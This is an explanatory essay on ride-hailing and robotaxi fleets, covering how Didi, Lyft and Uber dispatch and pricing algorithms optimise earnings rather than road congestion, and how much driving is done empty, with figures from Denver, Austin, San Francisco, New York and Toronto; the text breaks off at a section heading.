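# Ride-hailing, congestion and empty miles: what happens when algorithms optimise a fleet and not the road system

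## What were ride-hailing fleets supposed to do for city traffic?

Ride-hailing companies sell car trips through a phone app. A rider enters a destination, the app shows a price, and a nearby car comes to pick them up. Uber and Lyft run the best-known services in the United States, Didi in China and Ola in India. American law and much of the research call these firms transportation network companies, or TNCs. The business is about fifteen years old. Uber, Lyft and Didi together arranged more than 28 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries, according to Hall (2026), *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, an economist's review of the evidence. Uber alone handled 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026, or about 45 million a day, 16 per cent more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

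Ride-hailing accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the trips that people in the United States made in 2022, according to official figures that Hall cites. But the trips are concentrated in the middle of big cities. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) note in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* that they made up 15 per cent of all vehicle trips within San Francisco in 2016.

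Drivers own or rent most of the cars. The company's software matches each request to a car, sets the fare and steers drivers towards districts where the company expects demand. Fares rise when requests outnumber the cars nearby, which the industry calls surge pricing. Drivers choose when to work and where to wait, they can turn down trips, and many run two companies' apps at once.

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car with no human driver. The company controls its every movement, including when it goes out, which street it takes, and whether it parks or keeps circling between trips. An idle Uber driver can make some of these choices, and may pull over to save petrol or head for a favourite corner on a hunch. "Fleet operator" here means the company, whether or not people do the driving.

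### One trip in the researchers' terms

For example, a rider books a car for the four-mile trip from home to a restaurant downtown. The driver who gets the request has driven a mile around the neighbourhood since dropping off the last passenger. That mile is Period 1, awaiting a request. The half-mile to the rider's door is Period 2, and the four miles with the rider aboard are Period 3. Driving with no passenger, in Period 1 or Period 2, is deadheading. The total is five and a half vehicle miles travelled (VMT, or VKT in kilometres), of which 27 per cent is deadheading. The other 73 per cent is the car's utilisation rate, measured here as a share of distance, though it can also be measured as a share of time.

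Now suppose the four miles take 20 minutes in evening traffic but would take 12 on a clear road. The eight-minute difference is delay. The total delay for all vehicles, measured in vehicle hours, is a common measure of congestion for a whole city. If 300 vehicles lose eight minutes each, the total is 40 vehicle hours of delay.

The ride-hailing car suffers delay and also causes it. If it delays each of those 300 vehicles by two seconds, other people lose ten minutes in total, and the fare compensates none of them. Economists call this an external cost. Private cars impose it too, and it rises steeply as a road fills up. Erhardt and colleagues stress that total mileage is therefore a poor guide to congestion unless one knows when and where the cars drove.

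Whether the trip to the restaurant made traffic worse depends on what the rider would have done without ride-hailing. If they would have driven, their own car would have covered the four miles plus, say, half a mile looking for parking, so the ride-hail trip adds one mile. If they would have stayed at home or taken the bus, which was running anyway, it adds all five and a half. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from surveys, models or comparisons between cities, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in those estimates.

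### What the companies promised

In *Uber's plan to get more people into fewer cars*, a 2016 TED talk, Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and then chief executive, recalled that at the beginning "we just wanted to push a button and get a ride". The traffic argument came later with uberPOOL, a service for pooling, which means carrying separate parties in one car for part of the same journey. Uber kept seeing people request nearly the same ride at the same time. Kalanick argued that if two such rides were combined, each rider would pay up to 50 per cent less and the city would move the same people in fewer cars.

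He set this against the 7 billion hours that Americans spent in traffic each year. In eight months in Los Angeles, he said, uberPOOL had taken 7.9 million miles off the roads and kept 1,400 metric tons of carbon dioxide out of the air. Both figures depend on how uberPOOL passengers would otherwise have travelled, and Kalanick did not tell the audience how Uber had worked that out.

A few months later, at a meeting in Tianjin, Kalanick gave the example of 30 people who drive to work in 30 cars, each of which stands idle for 96 per cent of the day. The World Economic Forum's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* (2016) quotes him as saying that with Uber, "it's one car serving 30 people instead of 30 cars". He suggested that people might eventually keep a car for the weekend, as some people keep a horse.

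Lyft's version centred on ending private car ownership. In his essay *Lyft Co-Founder: The Third Transportation Revolution*, John Zimmer, the company's co-founder and president, predicted that self-driving fleets would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end in major U.S. cities" by 2025. Fortune (2016) reported this as a bold prediction that September. Zimmer estimated that a car cost its owner $9,000 a year, and he looked forward to cities turning parking spaces into places for people. Fortune (2018) reported that he was still describing an alternative to car ownership as Lyft's mission from the start. Neither prediction came true by its deadline.

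Having fewer cars doesn't necessarily mean less driving. A parked car takes up land but doesn't delay anyone. If one car serves 30 people one after another, the city needs much less parking, but the car still has to make 30 trips and drive empty between them. One car also isn't enough if all 30 people want to be at work by nine. The amount of driving falls only when people ride together or make fewer trips by car.

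The academic case came from the Senseable City Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Santi, Resta and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks*, calculated from about 150 million New York taxi trips that pooling could cut total trip length by 40 per cent or more, with little delay to passengers. Carlo Ratti and Assaf Biderman, the lab's director and associate director, presented the work in Scientific American's *How Driverless Cars Will Transform Cities* (2017), but described the 40 per cent as a cut in the number of cars rather than in total trip length. They added that a city which shared both cars and rides might need only 20 per cent of its existing cars.

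But they called such reductions theoretical and said that everything would depend on how willing people were to share. They also warned that self-driving cars might make travel so cheap per mile that people would abandon public transport, causing "surreal gridlock".

### How traffic could fall, and how it could rise

The routes by which ride-hailing might reduce traffic are much the same in Hall and in Erhardt and colleagues:

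- Pooled rides. Two parties who would each have driven alone travel in one car, and the detour to collect the second is shorter than the trip it replaces.
- Fewer cars owned. A household that can count on a ride for the odd late night or rainy morning may sell its car. With no car at the door, its members then take the bus or walk on most other days. This route is slow: Hall suggests that households take perhaps three to five years to adjust what they own.
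- Links to stations. A short ride can bring a railway station within reach of somebody who lives too far away to walk. It also covers the return journey. A person who took the train in can get a ride home at midnight, while a person who drove has to go back for the car.
- Less cruising for parking. A ride-hailing car drops its passenger and leaves, and the passenger never circles the block looking for a space.

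Ordinary ride-hail service always involves some empty miles, which work against all of these gains. They can cancel the parking gain entirely, as they did in the restaurant example. Erhardt and colleagues also note that 70 per cent of San Francisco's ride-hail drivers lived outside the city, so many may have added a commute on top of the three periods.

A rider who would otherwise have taken a bus, cycled, walked or stayed at home adds a car trip to the road. Kalanick described the last of these cases in 2016, when the interviewer raised drivers' pay in the conversation after his talk. He answered that lower fares lead people to use Uber at hours and in places where they would not have used it before. He meant this as good news for drivers, who would spend less of each hour waiting, but it also means more traffic.

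Finally, ride-hailing cars can slow traffic by stopping in a lane to let somebody in or out, which blocks the vehicles behind them. This happens most often on busy streets, because that is where the passengers are. Erhardt and colleagues therefore included pickups and drop-offs in their model separately from the miles driven.

The balance is hard to predict because a low fare has opposing effects on traffic. Pooled rides have to be cheap for people to put up with strangers and detours, but cheap rides also tempt people off the bus.

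Researchers disagree about whether ride-hailing made traffic worse overall. In San Francisco, weekday vehicle hours of delay rose by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2016. Erhardt and colleagues estimate that they would have risen by 22 per cent without ride-hailing. But Hall reports that Cairncross and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a 2026 meta-analysis and found an average effect on congestion that was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The individual estimates ranged from travel times 4.5 per cent shorter to 29 per cent longer.

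### The lab's change of mind

In this dispute, Ratti sided against the lab's earlier case for ride-sharing. In *Uber was supposed to help traffic. It didn't*, a September 2023 opinion piece for the San Francisco Chronicle, Ratti and Rossant (2023) recalled that MIT research had helped make that case. The subheading included the words "We were wrong." John Rossant founded CoMotion, a platform for sharing data.

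Slashdot's *Uber Was Supposed to Help Traffic. It Didn't* reproduces much of the piece. The two men call the research "technically right" and say that it took no account of changes in human behaviour. That is a fair description of the flaw. The lab had worked out how efficiently cars could serve a fixed record of taxi trips, which left out how passengers would respond to lower fares. Many of them left the bus and the subway. The admission is a little odd, because Ratti had described the same danger for self-driving cars in the 2017 article.

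The article cites later findings by other people as evidence. One, which Mission Local traces to the transport consultancy Schaller Consulting, is that uberPOOL added 2.6 miles of travel for each mile of personal driving it removed. The article matters as a retraction by people who had made the optimistic case, but it adds no independent measurement.

Ratti and Rossant feared the same mistake with robotaxis, on a far greater scale. People might overuse cars that are cheap and arrive immediately, and the resulting traffic would be "technically perfect but awful for our cities". They did not want to keep robotaxis out, because they thought the cars could connect homes with transit stops and help older and disabled people, provided that cities charged congestion fees and invested in mass transit and walking at the same time.

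### Robotaxis in 2026

The hopes of 2016 have since shifted to driverless cars. Risher (2025), writing as Lyft's chief executive in *Motoring down the AV superhighway*, said that autonomous vehicles "promise to reshape" how people get around and build cities. But Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, reports that Stephen Mattingly and Farah Naz, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, found that widespread adoption could increase both travel and congestion.

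The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its fleet of roughly 4,000 cars is small for that many cities. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

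California requires operators to file their figures with the state regulator. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In May 2025 it was giving some 250,000 a week across all its cities. Uber still handles about 900 trips worldwide, including deliveries, for every Waymo ride in California. Price is one reason to expect that gap to narrow, although a Waymo ride cost 31 to 41 per cent more than a comparable Uber or Lyft trip in a 2025 comparison that Hall cites. Hall argues that if driverless operation cuts costs substantially, ride-hailing could grow from 0.4 per cent of American trips to a much larger share.

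## What do fleet algorithms optimise, and which costs do they leave out?

A robotaxi fleet needs much the same software as a fleet of human drivers. *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022), a survey of the research, describes how this software handles a request. Pricing software quotes a fare. If the rider accepts, matching software picks a car, which drives to the pickup. After the drop-off, repositioning software suggests where the empty car should go to meet future requests. Human drivers can usually ignore the suggestion, so companies often pay them to follow it.

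The operator chooses what each of these programs optimises. Didi, Lyft and Uber have all published accounts of their choices, which concern fares, driver earnings, waiting times and completed trips. None of these accounts includes a goal of limiting the delay that the fleet causes to other traffic.

### Matching riders with cars

Qin, Tang and colleagues report in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that Didi originally sent each request to every free driver within a set radius and gave the trip to the first to accept. Uber at first gave each rider the closest free car. Both companies, like Lyft, now collect requests for a few seconds and match them as a batch. Uber says in *Matching riders with drivers* that it does this to shorten the average wait for everyone.

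Sending the nearest car to each rider can increase total pickup time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from Lyft with two free drivers, A and B. Rider 1 requests a car when B is two minutes away and A is three. Rider 2 then requests one from a spot five minutes from B and ten from A. If the software has already sent B to Rider 1, A has to drive ten minutes to Rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If the software waits for both requests, it can send A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, which reduces the total to eight minutes. Rider 1 waits one minute longer, and Rider 2 waits five minutes less.

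With thousands of riders and drivers, this becomes what mathematicians call an assignment problem. The software gives every possible pairing of a rider i with a driver j a weight, wᵢⱼ, which is a score for how good the match would be. It then sets aᵢⱼ to 1 for the pairs it matches and to 0 for all the others, so as to

maximise Σ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ

on condition that no driver gets more than one rider and no rider more than one driver. If the weight is minus the pickup time and both riders must get a car, the two assignments in the example score −12 and −8, and the software picks the second. Lyft discards the implausible pairs and solves the rest every few seconds with a standard technique such as the Hungarian method, which dates from 1955.

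The operator expresses its aims through the weights, and the mathematics is the same whatever they represent. Didi's basic version used the negative of the pickup distance as the weight. Qin, Tang and their co-authors explain that if Didi had used the fare alone, the software would have served the most expensive trips first when requests outnumbered cars. It would have sent cars on longer pickups to reach those trips and repeatedly passed over people who wanted short ones.

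Pickup distance is also Period 2 mileage, so at this stage what benefits the company largely benefits the road system too. In the Lyft example, the better match saves four minutes of empty driving, even though nobody designed the objective with traffic in mind.

### What a car's next location is worth

A trip leaves the car at the passenger's destination, and some destinations are better places to find the next passenger. Matching riders and drivers in batches by pickup distance ignores this difference. Didi and Lyft both began to account for it using reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which software learns from rewards which actions bring the most reward over time.

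Didi divides a city into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes. Its software uses past trips, typically a month of them, to estimate how much an average driver who is free in a given hexagon at a given time will bring in by the end of the day. This estimate is the value, V, of that place and time. The reward for a trip is its price, while waiting or cruising without a passenger earns zero reward.

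Lyft's reward is the driver's earnings in dollars, again with zero for idling. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 am, and one goes on to earn $300 and the other $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 am is their average, $225. Lyft's software revises its estimates continuously during the day, while the Didi system learned from stored data and then applied the result. In Miami, Lyft's values rose on New Year's Eve as drivers became scarce, then returned to about the previous week's levels over the last two days of that week.

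Leaving out cancellations, both companies weight a match by roughly the same formula:

w = r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the fare or the driver's earnings, V(s) is the value of the car's current place and time, and V(s′) is the value of the place and time at which the trip ends. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so raising it to the power of the duration d makes later money count for less. The software also uses w to update its estimate of V(s) after each trip, raising it slightly if w was positive and lowering it slightly if w was negative.

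Suppose a free car is somewhere its driver can expect to earn another $20. One rider wants a $15 trip to a quiet suburb, where the driver could then expect to earn $8. Another wants a $12 trip downtown, where the driver could then expect to earn $24. Without discounting future earnings, the suburban trip scores 15 + 8 − 20 = 3 and the downtown trip scores 12 + 24 − 20 = 16, so the car goes downtown even though the fare is lower.

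The last term also affects which car is chosen. When cars outnumber riders, the formula gives a higher score to a car whose current location has poor prospects. Qin, Tang and their co-authors count this as an advantage because it spreads the work more fairly. A longer pickup lowers the score, since the fare arrives later, but a distant car in a quiet area can still score higher than a closer car in a busy one. The learned system therefore allows some extra empty driving whenever future fares make up for it, which the old rule of minimum pickup distance did not.

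### How the companies tested it

Didi and Lyft tested new matching systems by switching whole cities back and forth between the old and new versions. Companies usually test software by giving the new version to half of their users, but that doesn't work for matching because both halves draw on the same drivers. If the new version moves a driver to a better place, riders in the other half benefit as well.

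In its tests, Didi alternated between algorithms every three hours and reversed the order the next day. Qin and colleagues report that a version with a neural network improved three measures by 0.5 to 2 per cent: total driver income, the share of requests that got a driver, and the share that ended in a completed trip. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a later Didi system that raised total driver income by 1.3 per cent in similar tests. After the full launch in one large international market, the team estimated gains of up to 5.3 per cent in the company's main performance measures.

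At Lyft, conditions took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so the company needed blocks of more than four hours and a longer experiment. It ran the test in all its cities in 2021. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13 per cent, rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Azagirre and colleagues estimate the benefit at millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in revenue a year.

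Uber now uses learned location values in more than 400 cities. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports that driver earnings rose 0.52 per cent and rider cancellations fell 2.2 per cent in the company's own switching tests.

These are careful experiments, and small percentages are worth a lot at this scale, but the published results don't measure traffic. The Lyft paper begins with the founders' vision of a world with "less pollution and traffic", but its results cover drivers, riders and revenue. Better matching probably shortened many pickups. It also produced millions of extra rides, and whether those added driving depends on how the riders would otherwise have travelled.

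Didi's engineers argue that the company's goals and less empty driving go together. If the number of drivers and their hours are fixed, every extra minute with a passenger is one minute less of waiting or driving to a pickup. That follows, but drivers choose their own hours. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) found in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* that after Uber raised its fares, drivers at first earned more per hour, so they worked more hours. Demand fell at the same time, and drivers ended up with passengers aboard for a smaller share of their working time. A matching system that raises hourly earnings might also draw in extra drivers and lose part of its gain in utilisation.

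### Surge pricing and the wild goose chase

Good matching can't help much when almost every car is busy, because the few free cars are far from most riders. Each long pickup also ties up a car that could have carried somebody. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) showed how this can make the whole service break down. Knoepfle worked at Uber, which supplied the data.

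Their model starts from simple accounting. At any moment each of L working drivers is idle, on the way to a pickup, or carrying a passenger. If Q trips start every minute, a pickup takes T minutes and a trip takes t minutes, then TQ drivers are on their way and tQ are carrying somebody. With I for the number of idle drivers,

L = I + TQ + tQ, and so Q = (L − I) / (T + t).

The pickup time, T, depends on the number of idle cars, I, because the nearest car is likely to be closer when more are idle. If cars are scattered evenly and drive in straight lines, halving the pickup time takes four times as many idle cars.

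Take an invented district with 100 drivers and 15-minute trips, where 20 idle cars are enough for five-minute pickups. The formula then gives these results:

| Average pickup | Idle drivers | On the way to a pickup | Carrying a passenger | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 56 | 7 | 37 | 148 |
| 5 minutes | 20 | 20 | 60 | 240 |
| 8 minutes | 8 | 32 | 60 | 240 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 49 | 49 | 196 |

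Very short pickups require more than half the drivers to wait idle. Five-minute and eight-minute pickups yield the same number of trips, but eight-minute pickups keep 12 more drivers on their way to riders at any moment. When pickups take 15 minutes, nearly half the fleet is driving to pickups and fewer people get a ride, a situation known as the wild goose chase. It then gets worse, because fewer trips mean lower earnings, so some drivers go home and the remaining cars are even further apart.

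By Castillo and colleagues' test, a market enters the danger zone when the ratio of idle drivers to drivers on their way to a pickup falls below a threshold. That threshold is the percentage by which pickup times shorten when the number of idle cars rises by 1 per cent. In the invented district it is 0.5, so the market is healthy when pickups take five minutes and the ratio is 1, but in trouble when they take eight minutes and the ratio is 0.25. For Manhattan, they estimated a threshold of between 0.25 and 0.5. In Uber's data from December 2016 to February 2017, pickup times, cancellations and unserved requests all rose steeply once the ratio dropped below their calculated threshold.

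A higher fare ends the chase by reducing requests until some cars are free again. A company that had to charge the same fare all week would need to set it at about the 92nd percentile of the fares that surge pricing would produce, so on this account surge pricing makes most rides cheaper. The operator could also turn requests away or refuse distant matches, but *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the published version of the paper, finds that surge pricing works better than either. *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) uses a later model based on Uber data and estimates that surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15 per cent of gross revenue, compared with a uniform price that Uber chooses.

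Surge pricing helps traffic somewhat by preventing the longest Period 2 drives and discouraging trips at busy times, when roads are often full. But the fare responds to a shortage of cars, not of road space, so there is no surge on a jammed street if free cars are plentiful. When a surge does occur, it attracts more drivers to the area.

Castillo and colleagues compare the wild goose chase to a traffic jam so severe that fewer cars get through per hour than on a less crowded road. Both happen because each user takes up capacity without paying for the effect on everyone else. The operator's price rises when its own cars run short, but only a few cities charge drivers for using congested roads. The 2017 model could not have shown an effect on traffic because it takes the length of a trip as given however many cars are working. Its measure of welfare is riders' benefit minus drivers' cost of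 working.

### Why idle cars move

The same accounting explains why operators want to reposition empty cars. A five-minute pickup is possible only if a free car is within five minutes of the rider when the request comes in, and the places with the most demand change during the day. Didi's value maps for one large Chinese city show high values in the suburbs before the morning rush, when many people are about to leave for the centre. The pattern reverses before the evening rush, so a car that drops somebody off in the suburbs at six in the evening is in the wrong place for its next trip.

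In principle, the software can treat a repositioning move as a match with an imaginary rider who wants to go to the busier district. Qin and colleagues describe this approach in their survey, but say that most companies run matching and repositioning as separate systems with different goals. Lyft's learned matching partly repositions drivers without any empty trips, by choosing paying trips that end in useful places. Azagirre and colleagues note that Lyft achieved these gains without spending money on relocating drivers.

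*Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that repositioning can save mileage compared with aimless cruising, since drivers who search for passengers at random lose income and add vehicle miles. But if a driver would otherwise have parked, the whole repositioning trip is extra driving, and it reduces total mileage only if it shortens the next pickup by more than its own length.

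Didi's dispatch model assigns a reward of zero to a car without a passenger, whether it cruises or stands still. The model accounts for the time used but not the miles driven. A human driver pays for petrol and may therefore decide to stay put. A robotaxi operator pays for energy and wear, so it has a reason to avoid pointless trips, but only until the expected fare exceeds a few dollars of running costs. Uber says it already uses its location values to match robotaxis with riders and to move them in advance to where it expects requests.

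Bigger fleets need fewer spare cars for each trip. In the invented district, suppose that two competing companies each have 100 drivers, keep 20 of them idle as a reserve, and offer five-minute pickups. If they merged, the 40 idle cars would be closer together and pickups would take about three and a half minutes. The combined fleet could then serve nearly 520 trips an hour instead of 480, with the same number of drivers. This is one reason to expect empty driving to vary with fleet size, though how much real fleets do has to be measured.

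### The published goals side by side

The table lists the goals that the companies' engineers describe, with the results they chose to measure.

| Account | What the software tries to increase | What the company measured in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Didi: Qin and colleagues | Trip prices, now and later in the day, with long pickups counting against a match | Total driver income; shares of requests assigned and completed |
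| Didi: Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues | The fare plus the gain in future fares, minus an adjustable penalty | Total driver income; shares of requests accepted and completed |
| Lyft: Azagirre and colleagues | Driver earnings, now and later | Requests with no driver; cancellations; five-star ratings; revenue |
| Uber: Uber | Rewards from completed trips, now and later, with zero for idling | Driver earnings; rider cancellations |

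Neither column includes delay to other road users. A more recent Didi system has the same focus, and *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports gains in matching efficiency and user experience.

The working software may contain more than the papers describe. Azagirre and colleagues list several features that they left out of their paper for simplicity, such as switching a driver from one rider to another. The software's objective could also include a term for traffic, though it would be odd for a company to add one and never mention it.

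Uber has come closest to accounting for its effect on traffic at airports, where the airport authority controls the roads and can complain. According to Uber, its ExpressMatch feature calls drivers to the pickup kerb only when there is room for them. A related feature, Prematch, gives a new rider to a driver already on the way to the pickup point. Uber compared average speeds on the surrounding roads and found that Prematch did no harm. It also reported that fewer drivers were looping through the airport empty. The company can therefore measure its effect on traffic when it has a reason to, but here it used road speed as a check on a finished product, and the kerb limit applies to a very short stretch of road.

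Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues score each match with a formula that ends with a penalty for "any business-related" concern. Their examples are pickup distance and waiting time, and the operator can set how heavily the penalty counts. Adding traffic delay to the penalty would require no new kind of mathematics, only a number for how much delay each car causes.

### The missing cost

Dispatch software already accounts for traffic to the extent that a slow road lengthens the predicted pickup time and so lowers the match's score. This includes the delay a car suffers, but working out the delay it causes other road users requires one more calculation.

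Transport planners often estimate travel time with a formula named after the US Bureau of Public Roads, which introduced it in the 1960s:

T = T₀(1 + 0.15(V/C)⁴)

T₀ is the travel time on an empty road, V is the number of vehicles per hour, and C is the road's capacity. A trip that takes ten minutes on an empty road takes 11.5 minutes at capacity, when V/C is 1, so a driver who joins the road then loses 1.5 minutes to traffic.

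The extra car also slows everyone else slightly. The increase in travel time for each vehicle is the derivative of T with respect to V, which is 0.6T₀V³/C⁴. Multiplying by the V vehicles on the road gives the total delay to others:

external delay = 0.6T₀(V/C)⁴

If a road is at capacity and carries 2,000 vehicles an hour, one more car delays each of them by only 0.18 seconds. No driver would notice that, but across all 2,000 vehicles it adds up to six minutes.

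With this formula, the delay a car causes others is always four times the delay to its own driver, because the exponent is four. That delay rises steeply as the road fills. One more car delays other people by a total of about 22 seconds at half capacity, two and a half minutes at 80 per cent of capacity, and more than 12 minutes at 20 per cent above capacity. An empty car causes as much delay as a full one. The formula is a rough average for a stretch of road and leaves out some effects, such as a car stopping in a traffic lane to let somebody out.

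An ordinary motorist bears none of the six minutes, but a fleet operator bears some because some of the delayed vehicles are its own. If its cars make up 15 per cent of the traffic, they are delayed by a total of 0.9 minutes and other people by 5.1. San Francisco's ride-hailing companies together made up that share of the city's vehicle trips in 2016, so each company's share was smaller.

The operator's share of the delay grows with its share of the traffic. It would bear three of the six minutes if it ran half the cars on the road, and all six if it ran every car. An operator whose robotaxis were the only vehicles in a city would have a strong incentive to keep traffic moving, since each unnecessary trip would slow its own cars. This is a reason to expect large fleets to cause less congestion than the same number of separate drivers.

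However, this argument assumes that the fleet replaces other cars and leaves total traffic unchanged. If the operator instead adds cars to the same road while everyone else keeps driving, until traffic is 20 per cent above capacity, its share roughly doubles, to 29 per cent. One more car then causes 12.4 minutes of delay, of which the fleet bears 3.6 and other people bear 8.8. The operator has a stronger incentive to limit its fleet than before, but each additional car does more harm to everyone else than it did when the fleet was small.

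The incentive also has no effect unless the operator acts on it. The published systems score each match using predicted travel times, which they treat as unaffected by the fleet's own cars. The score therefore leaves out the delay each car causes the rest of the fleet, whether the fleet makes up 1 per cent of traffic or 90. Learning from experience is unlikely to fix this, because each trip delays thousands of others by only a fraction of a second. The operator would have to estimate the delay and add it to the score. It has less reason to do so with human drivers, because drivers and passengers lose the time and the company loses only through fewer trips and lower demand. A robotaxi operator loses more directly, because delays use up its own cars' time.

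Repositioning shows the difference the missing cost can make. Suppose an empty robotaxi can wait where it is or take the ten-minute road, which is at capacity, to a busier district. The move would bring in an extra $3 in expected fares and cost $1 in energy and wear, so the operator would gain $2. If a minute of a vehicle's time is worth 50 cents, the six minutes of delay cost $3. The operator's own cars bear 45 cents of that, and other people bear the remaining $2.55. The operator still gains $1.55 after counting the delay to its own fleet, but the city as a whole is $1 worse off.

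Leaving out the external delay would matter less in matching than in pricing. Once the operator has accepted a request, the passenger's trip will happen whichever car it sends, so matching changes only the drive to the pickup. The fare affects whether the trip happens at all. A fare that included the external delay would be higher on a full road and almost unchanged on an empty one, even if both had the same number of free cars nearby.

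## How much of the driving is done with no passenger?

Ride-hailing cars with human drivers run empty for about a third of the distance they cover with the app on, and for a larger share if the drive home is included. Waymo's robotaxis in California run empty for more than 40 per cent of their distance. Published figures range from 20 to 75 per cent, partly because fleets differ and partly because researchers count different parts of the working day.

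Researchers also report empty miles either as a share of all miles driven or as a percentage of miles with a passenger, and the two are easy to confuse. If a car drives 50 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger, the first figure is 33% and the second is 50%.

### Denver, from the driver's seat

Because Uber and Lyft kept their data secret, Henao, Marshall and Janson (2019) collected their own for *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior*. One of the team, then a graduate student, drove a Honda Civic for both companies around Denver for 14 weeks in autumn 2016 and tracked his movements by GPS. He gave 416 rides in 65 shifts.

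He drove 4,951 miles, 2,930 of them with a passenger. He drove another 636 miles between a drop-off and the next request (Period 1), 601 to pickups, and 784 home at the end of shifts. He therefore had no passenger for 40.8 per cent of the distance, or 69 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger.

Henao and colleagues consider this a low estimate. The driver parked as soon as he could after each drop-off, refused pickups more than 15 miles away, and kept both apps open so that requests came sooner. He also left out the drive to work at the start of each shift. Half of his Period 1 drives were 0.2 miles or less, but the average was 1.5, so a few long ones made up most of the distance.

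The drive home, however, may make the figure too high. He averaged only about six rides a shift, so the drive home added nearly two miles per ride, and a full-time driver would spread it over more rides. Without the drive home, his empty share falls to 30 per cent. The bigger weakness is that the figure comes from one driver, with one home address and one set of habits.

A much larger dataset from Austin, Texas, gives a higher figure. RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing company, published records of 1.49 million trips from 2016 and 2017. Henao and colleagues calculate from these records that 49 per cent of the distance was driven with no passenger, or about 38 per cent if commuting is left out.

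### San Francisco, from the outside

The lowest well-known figure, 20 per cent, comes from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *TNCs Today* (2017). Researchers at Northeastern University collected the positions of available Uber and Lyft cars from the companies' systems every five seconds for six weeks. They could not see trips directly, so when a car stopped showing as available and later reappeared elsewhere, they inferred that it had carried a passenger in between.

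This method works well for counting cars and trips, but it can't show when the passenger got in. A car stops being available once its driver accepts a request, so the drive to the pickup looks the same as the ride. Henao and colleagues point out that the 20.3 per cent therefore excludes pickup driving, which is counted as passenger distance. The data also omit commuting and any trip that started or ended outside the city, including trips to the airport.

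The San Francisco figure is best read as an estimate of Period 1 alone. The equivalent figure for the Denver driver, excluding his commute, was 15 per cent, so there is no reason to think San Francisco's fleet was unusually efficient.

### Company records in California, New York and Toronto

Regulators can require the companies to hand over their records, though the quality varies. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *TNCs 2020* (2023) used Uber's state filings for September 2019 to August 2020 to estimate that almost 30 per cent of the company's carbon dioxide emissions in California came from cars with no passenger. Emissions are only roughly proportional to distance, and the filings gave two incompatible totals for distance, 662 million miles and 1.6 billion, so I would not rely heavily on any percentage calculated from them.

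Ride-hailing cars in Manhattan south of 96th Street had no passenger for 41 per cent of their working time, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York’s For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019). For an average 20-minute trip, the driver spent about eight minutes waiting for the request and five and a half driving to the pickup.

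The two agencies call all of this "cruising", even when the driver has stopped. They chose to measure hours because a double-parked car adds no mileage but still blocks a lane. Kerb space is so scarce in that part of Manhattan that they thought most waiting drivers were either double-parked or driving around.

Toronto has the best records for a human-driven fleet. The city requires every company to report the time and distance of each of the three periods, and then removes the overlaps between apps. A driver with a Lyft passenger may still have the Uber app open, so Uber's records alone would show an empty car.

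In *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?*, Young, Allen and Wang (2026) used these records to study about 87 million trips in 2025. The cars drove just over 3 million kilometres a day, including about 1.08 million, or roughly a third, with no passenger. But drivers had no passenger for about 48 per cent of their time on the apps, up from 36.3 per cent in 2022. The companies paid them almost entirely for time on trips, so their paid time fell from 38 minutes an hour to 31.

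Drivers seem to do a lot of their waiting parked, since their cars were empty for 48 per cent of the time but only a third of the distance. On those figures, cars averaged a little over half the speed when empty that they did with a passenger, as you would expect if they stood still for nearly half of the empty time. The extra waiting since 2022 doesn't seem to have added much driving per trip. Bazzo, Saleh and Hatzopoulou, in *Greenhouse gas emissions trends and fleet renewal of ride-hailing in Toronto, Canada*, put the empty share of distance at 33 to 37 per cent in 2022 and 2023, about the same as in 2025. The two teams processed the records differently, so small differences between their figures mean little.

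Individual drivers differ widely from the average. Bazzo and colleagues found that people who drove more than 400 kilometres a week had no passenger for 32 per cent of the distance, against about 55 per cent for those who drove least. Inexperience may explain part of the gap. Some low-mileage drivers also deliver food, or take only passengers going their way. A person who leaves the app on during a journey they were making anyway adds to the empty kilometres in the records but not to the traffic.

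### Conventional taxis drove empty more

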